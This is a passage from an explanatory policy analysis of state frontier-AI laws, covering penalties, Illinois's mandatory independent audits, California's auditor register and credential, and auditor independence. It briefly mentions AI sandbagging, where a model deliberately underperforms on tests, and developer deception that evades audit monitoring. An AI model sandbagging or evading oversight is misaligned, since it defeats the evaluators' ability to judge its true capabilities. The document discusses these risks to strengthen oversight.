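Critics blamed political pressure for the lower figures. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* quoted Senator Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, as saying New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and investors. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought Leading the Future had scared the governor, and San Francisco Public Press reported that the group had also donated to her re-election campaign. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign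 donations had no effect on government decisions. Assembly Member Bores, the other sponsor, had himself recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. The timing supports the critics' suspicions but doesn't show why she chose the lower figures.

A better argument for lower penalties than consistency is that a $30 million penalty for breaking a promise would give companies another reason to promise less. The amended act mostly enforces what companies promise, whereas the original act imposed safety standards of its own. Honest mistakes can also be violations, so high penalties could punish a careful company for misreading its own framework. But the penalty already depends on severity, so a court could treat an honest mistake leniently even if the maximum were higher.

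The cut in penalties made less difference to the largest developers than its size would suggest. In the worked example, even the original $10 million penalty would have left the developer $290 million ahead. The original penalties would have mattered much more if a court had counted each day as a separate violation, because 90 days could then have cost the developer up to $2.68 billion. For a single breach, removing the option of an injunction may have weakened deterrence more than cutting the penalty did, because a court order could have taken away the developer's reason for releasing the model early.

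New York's law will still add some deterrence for companies that California already regulates, because a second attorney general will be able to sue over much of the same conduct from 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted New York's penalty amounts in July 2026, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 too. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support suggests that penalties of this size didn't worry them much, though they may also have expected to comply or wanted their competitors to face the same rules.

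## Why require independent audits, and what do they check?

In an independent audit, an outside examiner uses a company's internal records to check what it has told the public. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires one. The auditors will check whether developers kept their promises and met their disclosure duties, but they won't certify that a model is safe.

### The case for an outside check

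California and New York leave developers to judge their own compliance unless the attorney general intervenes. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could rely only on published documents, and OpenAI responded by citing its own experts. An auditor could have read the internal records and told the public whether they supported OpenAI's position.

In its June 2025 report, California's expert working group named third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public disclosure as the main ways to make developers more transparent. It also recommended legal protection, known as safe harbours, for outsiders who test models in good faith. SB 53 requires public disclosure and protects whistleblowers but leaves third-party evaluation optional.

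Illinois requires AI developers to undergo independent audits. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release about the bill's sponsor, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, describes yearly audits "assessing compliance with the law". The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the main change from earlier laws, which relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves. Governor JB Pritzker presented the act as promoting both safety and growth, calling Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

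Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Frontier AI Auditing* why publishing more information can't replace an audit. Some details should stay confidential, such as exactly how a company detects misuse, and many others mean little to a reader without technical training. An auditor can study both kinds of information and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Investors rely on the same arrangement when they read a company's audited accounts.

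The paper also explains why voluntary assessments aren't enough. Most outside assessments of AI use only public information and public products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts that let them influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. A legal duty means developers can't choose to have no audit. The weakness the paper describes in self-assessment is real, although several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits.

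Audits could also raise the chance that the state discovers a breach. But the penalties are so small that the published report may matter more, because customers, journalists and people suing the company can read it.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Airia. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

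The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the audit clause sets neither a deadline for finishing the audit nor the period it must cover. Illinois's duty to follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have almost nothing to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

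Auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and they must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Their report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- a description of any material deviation, the reasons for it, and any recommendations for improvement;
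- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditors reviewed, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Internal controls are the arrangements that make people follow a rule, such as a release system that stays locked until the safety team has recorded its test results. An auditor who assesses them can criticise a company that kept every promise this year only because one careful employee remembered to. Unlike a list of past breaches, the assessment also helps readers judge whether the company will keep its promises next year.

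The words "substantially" and "material" give auditors a lot of discretion. An auditor might leave out a test that finished two days late but would have to report one that never took place. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text has no such qualifier and applies whenever a developer "fails to comply" with its framework. A small breach could therefore be a violation without appearing in the audit report, and a favourable report doesn't prevent the attorney general from suing.

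Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer will want its summary to present the findings favorably, but the ban on false or misleading statements about its compliance limits how much it can slant them.

The state has no automatic right to the full report. When officials ask to see it, the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, which could include the facts that explain a deviation. But the Act exempts any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected investigators to obtain them sometimes, perhaps by subpoena. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed,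 plus five years.

### Does the audit cover the Act, the framework or the model?

Published summaries of Illinois's audit requirement differ on what the audits check. DLA Piper (2026) says that the state requires audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them safety audits of frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes independent inspections of AI systems. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, however, says that auditors verify compliance with the developer's own safety rules, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a "compliance audit".

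The statute supports the narrower descriptions, because it requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The audit therefore covers more than the framework but less than the whole Act. Section 10 requires developers to write, publish, follow and update a framework, issue transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also limits what they may redact.

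The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the audit need not cover either. An auditor could still find some problems with how a company handles incidents, because every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the auditor must check whether the company did what it described.

Section 17 also makes it less clear whether the audit covers incident reports. It sets out which federal standards a developer may follow instead of the Illinois Act, and it requires those standards to include audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to the audits "required by this Act". The drafters may have believed that their own audit covered incident reports. But Section 10 creates the audit duty, so its wording should decide the question unless the legislature changes it.

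The statute does not require the auditor to determine whether a model is safe, though the ban on false statements can bring the auditor close to that question. If a company announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10 has to look at what the company knew when it made that claim. Even then, because of the good-faith exemption, the auditor would ask whether the claim was reasonable, and a company that made no safety claims would avoid the inquiry.

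### Three questions about one promise

An auditor can check whether a company has the required documents, whether it followed its procedures, and whether its model is safe enough. Each check needs different evidence, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

Suppose a company's framework says the company will test every new model's ability to help make a biological weapon, using a set of questions written by experts. If a model scores 60% or more, the company won't release it until a filter blocks dangerous answers and the head of safety has approved the result. The company tests a new model, reports a score of 52%, and releases it without the filter.

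| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor finds in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the documents exist? | The framework and transparency report, in full; the written test result | The framework contains the promise and the transparency report summarises the test |
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Dated test logs; records showing which version the team tested; results of every attempt; interviews with the testers | The team tested a version from three weeks before release, and the company trained the model further afterwards |
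| Is the model safe enough? | New tests without safety filters; biologists' judgement of the answers; a standard for how much risk is acceptable | The model gives practical laboratory advice that the written questions didn't measure |

A clerk could check the documents in an afternoon, but checking the procedure takes much longer and depends on records that the company might not have kept. The auditor would also have to interpret the promise to decide whether the later training produced a "new model". If it did, the company released that model without the required test, which looks like a material deviation. If it produced only a minor update, the company may have complied. The framework's rule on when a modified model needs a new report might help settle this.

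The first two rows don't show whether the company chose a good test or a sensible threshold. To judge that, the auditor would need people who understand both biology and AI, and access to the model's answers with its safeguards switched off. The auditor might also need to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Even with excellent evidence, the auditor would need a standard for acceptable risk, which none of the three states has set.

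An Illinois auditor must answer the questions about documents and procedures. Apart from a limited check on the developer's public claims, the auditor leaves it to the developer to judge whether the model is safe. In this example, an auditor who decided that the later version was only an update could truthfully report substantial compliance while the model was giving dangerous advice.

### How confident an auditor can be

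An auditor who interviews staff and repeats a company's tests can reach much stronger conclusions about a promise than one who only reads what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit's result.

| Level | Length and access | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
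| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Obvious dangerous capabilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the workings of key systems, log samples, decision records and staff | Careless practice; selective use of favourable results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
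| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

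The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026, it expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. It called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with current methods. The paper acknowledges that the costs are loose estimates.

An auditor would need something like AAL-2 to answer Illinois's main question properly. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they could miss the untested version in the example. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-2, auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is almost exactly what an Illinois auditor has to find out.

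The Act doesn't set a level, however. It gives auditors access to "materials" without mentioning interviews, test runs or use of the model. An auditor could argue that "all materials reasonably necessary" includes test logs, and perhaps the model itself. But a developer that wanted a quick, cheap audit could offer only its written policies and look for an auditor willing to accept them.

Cost adds to that temptation. The maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million, about what a single AAL-2 audit might cost, so a company that skipped its first audit might lose little money. But later violations carry a higher maximum penalty, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, so skipping audits is a poor long-term plan. Companies are more likely to buy the least demanding audit the law allows.

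Auditors can also go wrong by examining too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might study a well-run public product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. A company might protect its customer-facing service well but guard its model weights less well against theft. Safe components can also become dangerous in combination, such as when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation is given tools that let it act over many steps.

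Illinois avoids part of this problem because a developer's framework applies to all its frontier models and must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. An auditor who tested only the flagship product would not have checked compliance with Section 10. This is another reason not to describe the duty as an audit of a model.

### How New York lost its audit clause

New York's RAISE Act had an audit clause for part of its history. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine listed a yearly independent audit of safety protocols among the Act's duties. The developer would have had to publish a redacted summary report, send a copy to the state's homeland security division, and keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Illinois has the same retention period, so its drafters may have borrowed from New York's clause.

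It isn't clear when the audit clause was dropped. The law firm's list combines a spending threshold from the bill that passed in June with penalties from the deal Governor Hochul made in December, so it doesn't clearly show which text contained the clause. If the clause was still in the bill when she began negotiating, it was dropped when she replaced the text with one based on SB 53, which has no audit requirement.

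Neither side seems to have given a public reason for dropping audits specifically. Hochul's signing memo described the changes as "certain clarifications" and mentioned published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and the new oversight office. She defended the overall rewrite as a way to match California, while the bill's sponsors blamed industry pressure. City & State New York listed the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs as what the sponsors had lost in the negotiations, but did not mention the audit. Assembly Member Bores told the outlet that California's SB 53 was "merely a first step".

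On 15 May 2026, Senator Gounardes proposed a bill to add yearly third-party verification to the amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would improve on the Illinois audit by requiring the verifier to report every instance of noncompliance with the framework, not only material ones, and to check whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier would also compare the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with the verifier's own findings.

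The bill would also give the state a larger role. The oversight office or the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request. The office would set the level of access that developers must provide and, from 2029, accredit the verifiers. The verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report, so the developer couldn't choose which findings to emphasise. Illinois has none of these provisions, but it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which Gounardes's bill doesn't mention.

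### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Accounting has an established body of rules, known as "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has nothing comparable. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether a company had "substantially complied" without either being clearly wrong.

The lack of standards matters less for auditing procedures than it would for auditing safety, because auditors can check procedures against the company's own framework. An auditor can find out whether a promised test took place without an agreed definition of a dangerous model. This works for precise promises but not for one as vague as OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. Gounardes's bill sensibly addresses this problem by requiring the verifier to identify where a framework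 needs more clarity and detail. Illinois auditors could do something similar in their recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues suggest creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Such a body would take time to establish, but waiting for perfect standards would delay the practical experience needed to write them.

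Developers also have good reason to worry that audits will expose their secrets. An auditor may see unreleased models, security plans and research worth billions of dollars, and may work for a competitor the following month. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Every additional person with access increases the risk.

Illinois lets developers require auditors to read material on company premises, restrict their note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality rules on them. Companies already use similar arrangements in mergers, when a small "clean team" studies a rival's confidential information without sharing it with colleagues who make commercial decisions. Newer technical methods are less mature. OpenMined has tested software for protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only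 on small systems not in production use.

These protections can also weaken an audit. An examiner who can't copy a log or take notes will struggle to notice that two documents from different months contradict each other. The Illinois Act doesn't specify who decides when a restriction goes too far. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for such disputes, and say that an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors may. Illinois auditors can at least use their description of the information they reviewed to show what they didn't see.

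Audits may also turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues themselves warn. A company could prepare a file for each promise, and its auditor could confirm each year only that the file was complete. The assessment of internal controls offers some protection, because it requires the auditor to consider how the company really makes decisions. Interviews with junior staff and surprise requests for records would help more, but the Act requires neither.

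A yearly schedule makes the problem worse because developers change models, filters and tools throughout the year. The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Illinois requires only the yearly audit. If a company skipped a safety test in February, the public might not learn of it until the following winter, long after the model's release.

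The most serious danger is false assurance. Customers who read that a developer passed its "safety audit" may conclude that its models are safe, when the auditor found only that the company mostly followed rules it wrote for itself. Several law firms and newspapers already describe the Illinois audit as a safety audit. At the lower assurance levels, an auditor is also unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

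This is a better reason to describe audit results accurately than to drop audits. Illinois requires the audit report to explain its methods and sources, but doesn't require the same of the summary, which most people will read instead. Requiring every summary to give the assurance level and state that the auditor did not judge the model's safety would add almost no work. Until Illinois adds such a rule, the ban on misleading statements offers some protection, because a developer that advertised a favourable audit as proof that its model is safe would give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

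## Who may audit a frontier developer, and what keeps the auditor independent?

A company that needs an audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports a serious breach may therefore lose next year's contract, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's methods can look for a more lenient one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. An auditor that charged nothing would still be under this pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to study unreleased models.

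Auditors may also own shares in the developer, hope for a job there, or have helped write the procedures they are examining. Illinois and California have responded mainly by banning some of these ties and requiring auditors to disclose others. Both states still let the developer choose its auditor.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets rules for anyone who sells compliance audits, and SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state give some auditors an extra credential. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said, quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to be audited, so companies in California can still assess their own compliance.

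The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This includes audits of much more ordinary products than frontier models, and would also include an examination of whether a developer followed its safety framework. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably wouldn't qualify unless it was part of a compliance check, so specialist testers could keep doing much of their current work without registering.

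It is less clear whether an auditor doing Illinois's yearly audit at a San Francisco company would have to register. "State law" in AB 1405 probably means California law, because registering auditors must list the California laws they audit under. But a developer will usually have one framework for both states. An auditor who checks it for Illinois is also checking what SB 53 requires, so a cautious auditor would register.

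To register, an auditor must give the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, its contact details, its certifications, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration involves no examination, so it is weak evidence of the quality of an auditor's work. The agency will publish the auditor's information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

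The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee is allowed;
- evaluate its own work, such as a control or safety assessment it designed for the developer;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

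People conducting an audit also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while they are taking part. Earlier versions of the bill also barred them from accepting one for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, a lead auditor could sign a favourable report and begin job talks with the developer as soon as the audit ends. This is a serious weakness in a field where developers can pay far more than auditors, because the hope of a job can influence a report before anyone mentions one.

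The auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed its internal safety rules within that scope. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access, so if a developer refused to let auditors see its test logs, the report would record the refusal.

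AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The public and the attorney general have no automatic right to see it. But the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least 10 years, so an attorney general with a subpoena might find evidence in the auditor's files that the developer had lawfully deleted.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against their own employees for doing so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. Removal would be severe for a small firm that depends on compliance audits but could have little effect on a large consultancy.

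The act treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. It deems them to meet its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The exemption avoids duplicating the detailed conflict-of-interest rules accountants already have. However, the board will have to judge work on AI systems that may be well outside its experience.

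### State designation as an IVO

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can assess risk as well as compliance. The state designates them as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the audited company's control.

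An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor next time. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. Even if its contract guarantees the first year's fee whatever it finds, the auditor would risk the other $4 million by writing a critical report.

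The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover conflicts of interest, poor documentation, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failures. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. These reports could show that an IVO had come to depend on one customer, especially if the agency required figures.

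Developers will have some influence over the rules for their auditors. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge of how the systems work, but the engineers' employers would benefit from lenient criteria. Including rival companies helps only where their interests differ, and none of them is likely to want an expensive audit.

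### What a developer gains from an audit

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge or jury can consider the audit when deciding whether the developer was careful, but can still find against the developer. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning of this wording unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

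Earlier versions of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models as safe. Certification would have protected developers against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage.

| Version of SB 813 | What the developer needed | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Certification at the time of the injury | An affirmative defence, so proof of certification could defeat the claim |
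| Later amendment | Certification at the time of the injury | The court would presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
| Final law | An audit under a standard identified by the agency | The court can weigh the audit with the other evidence |

If a hospital sued a developer because an AI agent had damaged the hospital's computer systems, the early version would have let the developer win by showing its certificate, even if it had been careless. Under the later amendment, the hospital would have had to overcome a presumption in the developer's favour. Now the developer can show that it had an audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never examined the agent's access to outside networks. The hospital might also use the audit against the developer if the report described a weakness that the developer ignored.

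The clause ties this benefit to the standard the auditor used, so on a plain reading the auditor doesn't have to be an IVO. It also covers only lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. If the attorney general sued a developer under SB 53 for breaking its framework, the clause wouldn't help the developer, though a favourable report might still be useful evidence.

Dropping the liability shield was a good decision on balance. A shield would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to them, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The final law avoids that problem but leaves demand for audits weak. A developer may decide against an audit that costs $1 million, exposes its secrets and only might help in court.

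### Earlier deadlines, and auditors inside the laboratory

Nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for opening the auditor register from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, the date set by the legislature, so auditors will be able to register for just over a year before they have to.

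The order also asked for advice on stronger measures. The most ambitious would require large frontier developers to host IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. Under other measures, IVOs would verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and check that each developer's emergency shutdown system worked. Newsom chose the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich to help, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

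Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, an IVO based inside a laboratory could see test results before anyone summarised them, and it would know when a new version of a model replaced the one the company had tested. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. Embedding auditors makes most sense if the developer can't choose or remove them, and if they rotate before they become too comfortable.

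The Government Operations Agency's recommendations, published on 16 November, would make the state responsible for baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would also get sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The agency also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers would no longer hire their own auditors.

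These proposals would add much of what AB 1405 and SB 813 leave out, but they won't be binding unless the legislature passes them. Members can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

### Illinois's ban on financial interests

In Illinois, neither a developer nor its yearly auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An auditing firm can't own shares in the developer it audits, nor can the developer invest in the firm. The ban on developer investment matters because a young auditing firm looking for investors might well find them among the large AI companies.

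The ban can't sensibly cover the audit fee, or no developer could pay for the audit the law requires. Because the fee is allowed, the auditor may still hope to be hired again, which is the most common conflict and the hardest to remove. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose any conflicts outside the ban and explain how the auditor manages them.

| | California, registered auditor | California, IVO | Illinois, yearly auditor |
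|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use one? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Financial ties | None likely to impair independence; reasonable fee allowed | Market-rate fee allowed, but it can't depend on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Staff who move between the two | No job talks during the audit; 12-month bar on some former employees | Same rules when the IVO conducts a covered audit | Report must disclose conflicts among audit staff |
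| Main sanction against the auditor | Removal from the register | Suspension or loss of designation | No state register or licence to lose |

California has more detailed rules for auditors, but Illinois is the state that requires audits. A developer subject to both states' laws could combine the two by choosing an IVO for its Illinois audit, though neither state's law requires it to.

### What happened when Gujarat assigned the auditors

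The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, much as Illinois's developers will.

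The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules. Plants in the other half went on choosing their own auditors. For the plants under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of the places the auditor had reported on.

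In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which carelessness doesn't easily explain. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

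Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings varied among plants. The fall was modest, and most of it came from the heaviest polluters. It was still striking, because the researchers changed only the auditing and the pollution limits stayed the same.

Because the plants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence about any single rule, because the researchers introduced assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A state that copied only central payment couldn't count on the same effect.

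### What carries over to a market of a few developers

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy. New York and Illinois could add audit fees to the administrative costs they will charge large developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating advanced AI similarly recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

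Random assignment is harder with so few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to cover them. If California had five large developers and three qualified auditors, at least two rivals would always share an auditor. A developer would also have a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor again the next year, and a single conflict of interest could leave it with only two candidates. Assignment would still help, because an auditor would no longer lose its next contract for writing a critical report.

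Changing auditors every year would also waste what each one learns, since an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains, tests and releases its models. A state could instead choose the auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years and forbid the developer to end it early. The auditor would have time to learn the developer's systems and wouldn't have to please the developer to keep the job, though the state would need a way to replace an auditor that did bad work.

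Repeat checks would work for only some parts of an AI audit. A second auditor can confirm that a safety test took place on a certain date, or rerun it if the developer has kept that version of the model. But two honest experts could disagree about whether a vague promise required the test at all, a problem that doesn't arise when rechecking a pollution reading. Every repeat check would also expose the developer's secrets to more people. A reasonable compromise would be to recheck a small random sample of factual findings. Auditors wouldn't know which findings would be rechecked, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them.

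Developers may not respond as the plants did. An honest pollution report exposed a plant to action by a regulator, but AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to send their reports to the state. The maximum penalties for a frontier developer are also small compared with the value of a release. Better auditors would make the reports more truthful, but this may not change much if only the company reads them.

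### Who could do the work

Few organisations can yet audit both a frontier developer's conduct and its technical claims. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have tested frontier models, but they are small and specialised. Accounting firms have many staff who can examine internal controls, but few could judge a biological-weapons test. BABL AI, which already audits AI systems, supported an early version of AB 1405, and its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified for the bill. His support shows that some auditors want to work under state rules, though firms like his also stand to gain customers from them.

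Business groups used this shortage as an argument against requiring audits. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee instead concluded from the letter that California lacked a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and how to hold auditors accountable, and that the two bills would supply one.

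The committee is right that rules have to come before a trustworthy auditing profession, but rules alone won't create one. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, with results sent to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. As of December 2026, California is building a system for qualifying auditors without guaranteeing that any frontier developer will hire them. Illinois will create some demand for audits, and more models will fall under these laws. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in July 2026.

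Strict rules on independence make the shortage worse. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that make them, and AB 1405 excludes some of these people for a year after they leave. The ban on auditing one's own work could disqualify a testing firm that had designed part of a developer's safety assessment. These exclusions are justified, because an expert with a conflict of interest may produce a bad report that is more convincing than an amateur's. But a developer may have to use different people for its usual testing and its compliance audits.

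AB 1405 allows organisations to pool their skills, since the people assigned to an audit must have the necessary knowledge "collectively". An accounting firm could examine the decision records while biologists and machine-learning researchers studied the tests. Combining specialists in this way is probably the quickest way to build competent teams. Illinois's audits will begin before California's registration becomes compulsory, so early teams may have to work out their methods with little official guidance.

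### The objection about fragmented standards

TechNet also argued that a California standard for auditing AI would add to a patchwork of state rules. In a 2026 letter to the Assembly committee, it cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, each with its own process and assumptions. Developers working across state lines might face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". For instance, one state could ask for a test with a model's safeguards switched off, while another accepted only tests of the finished product.

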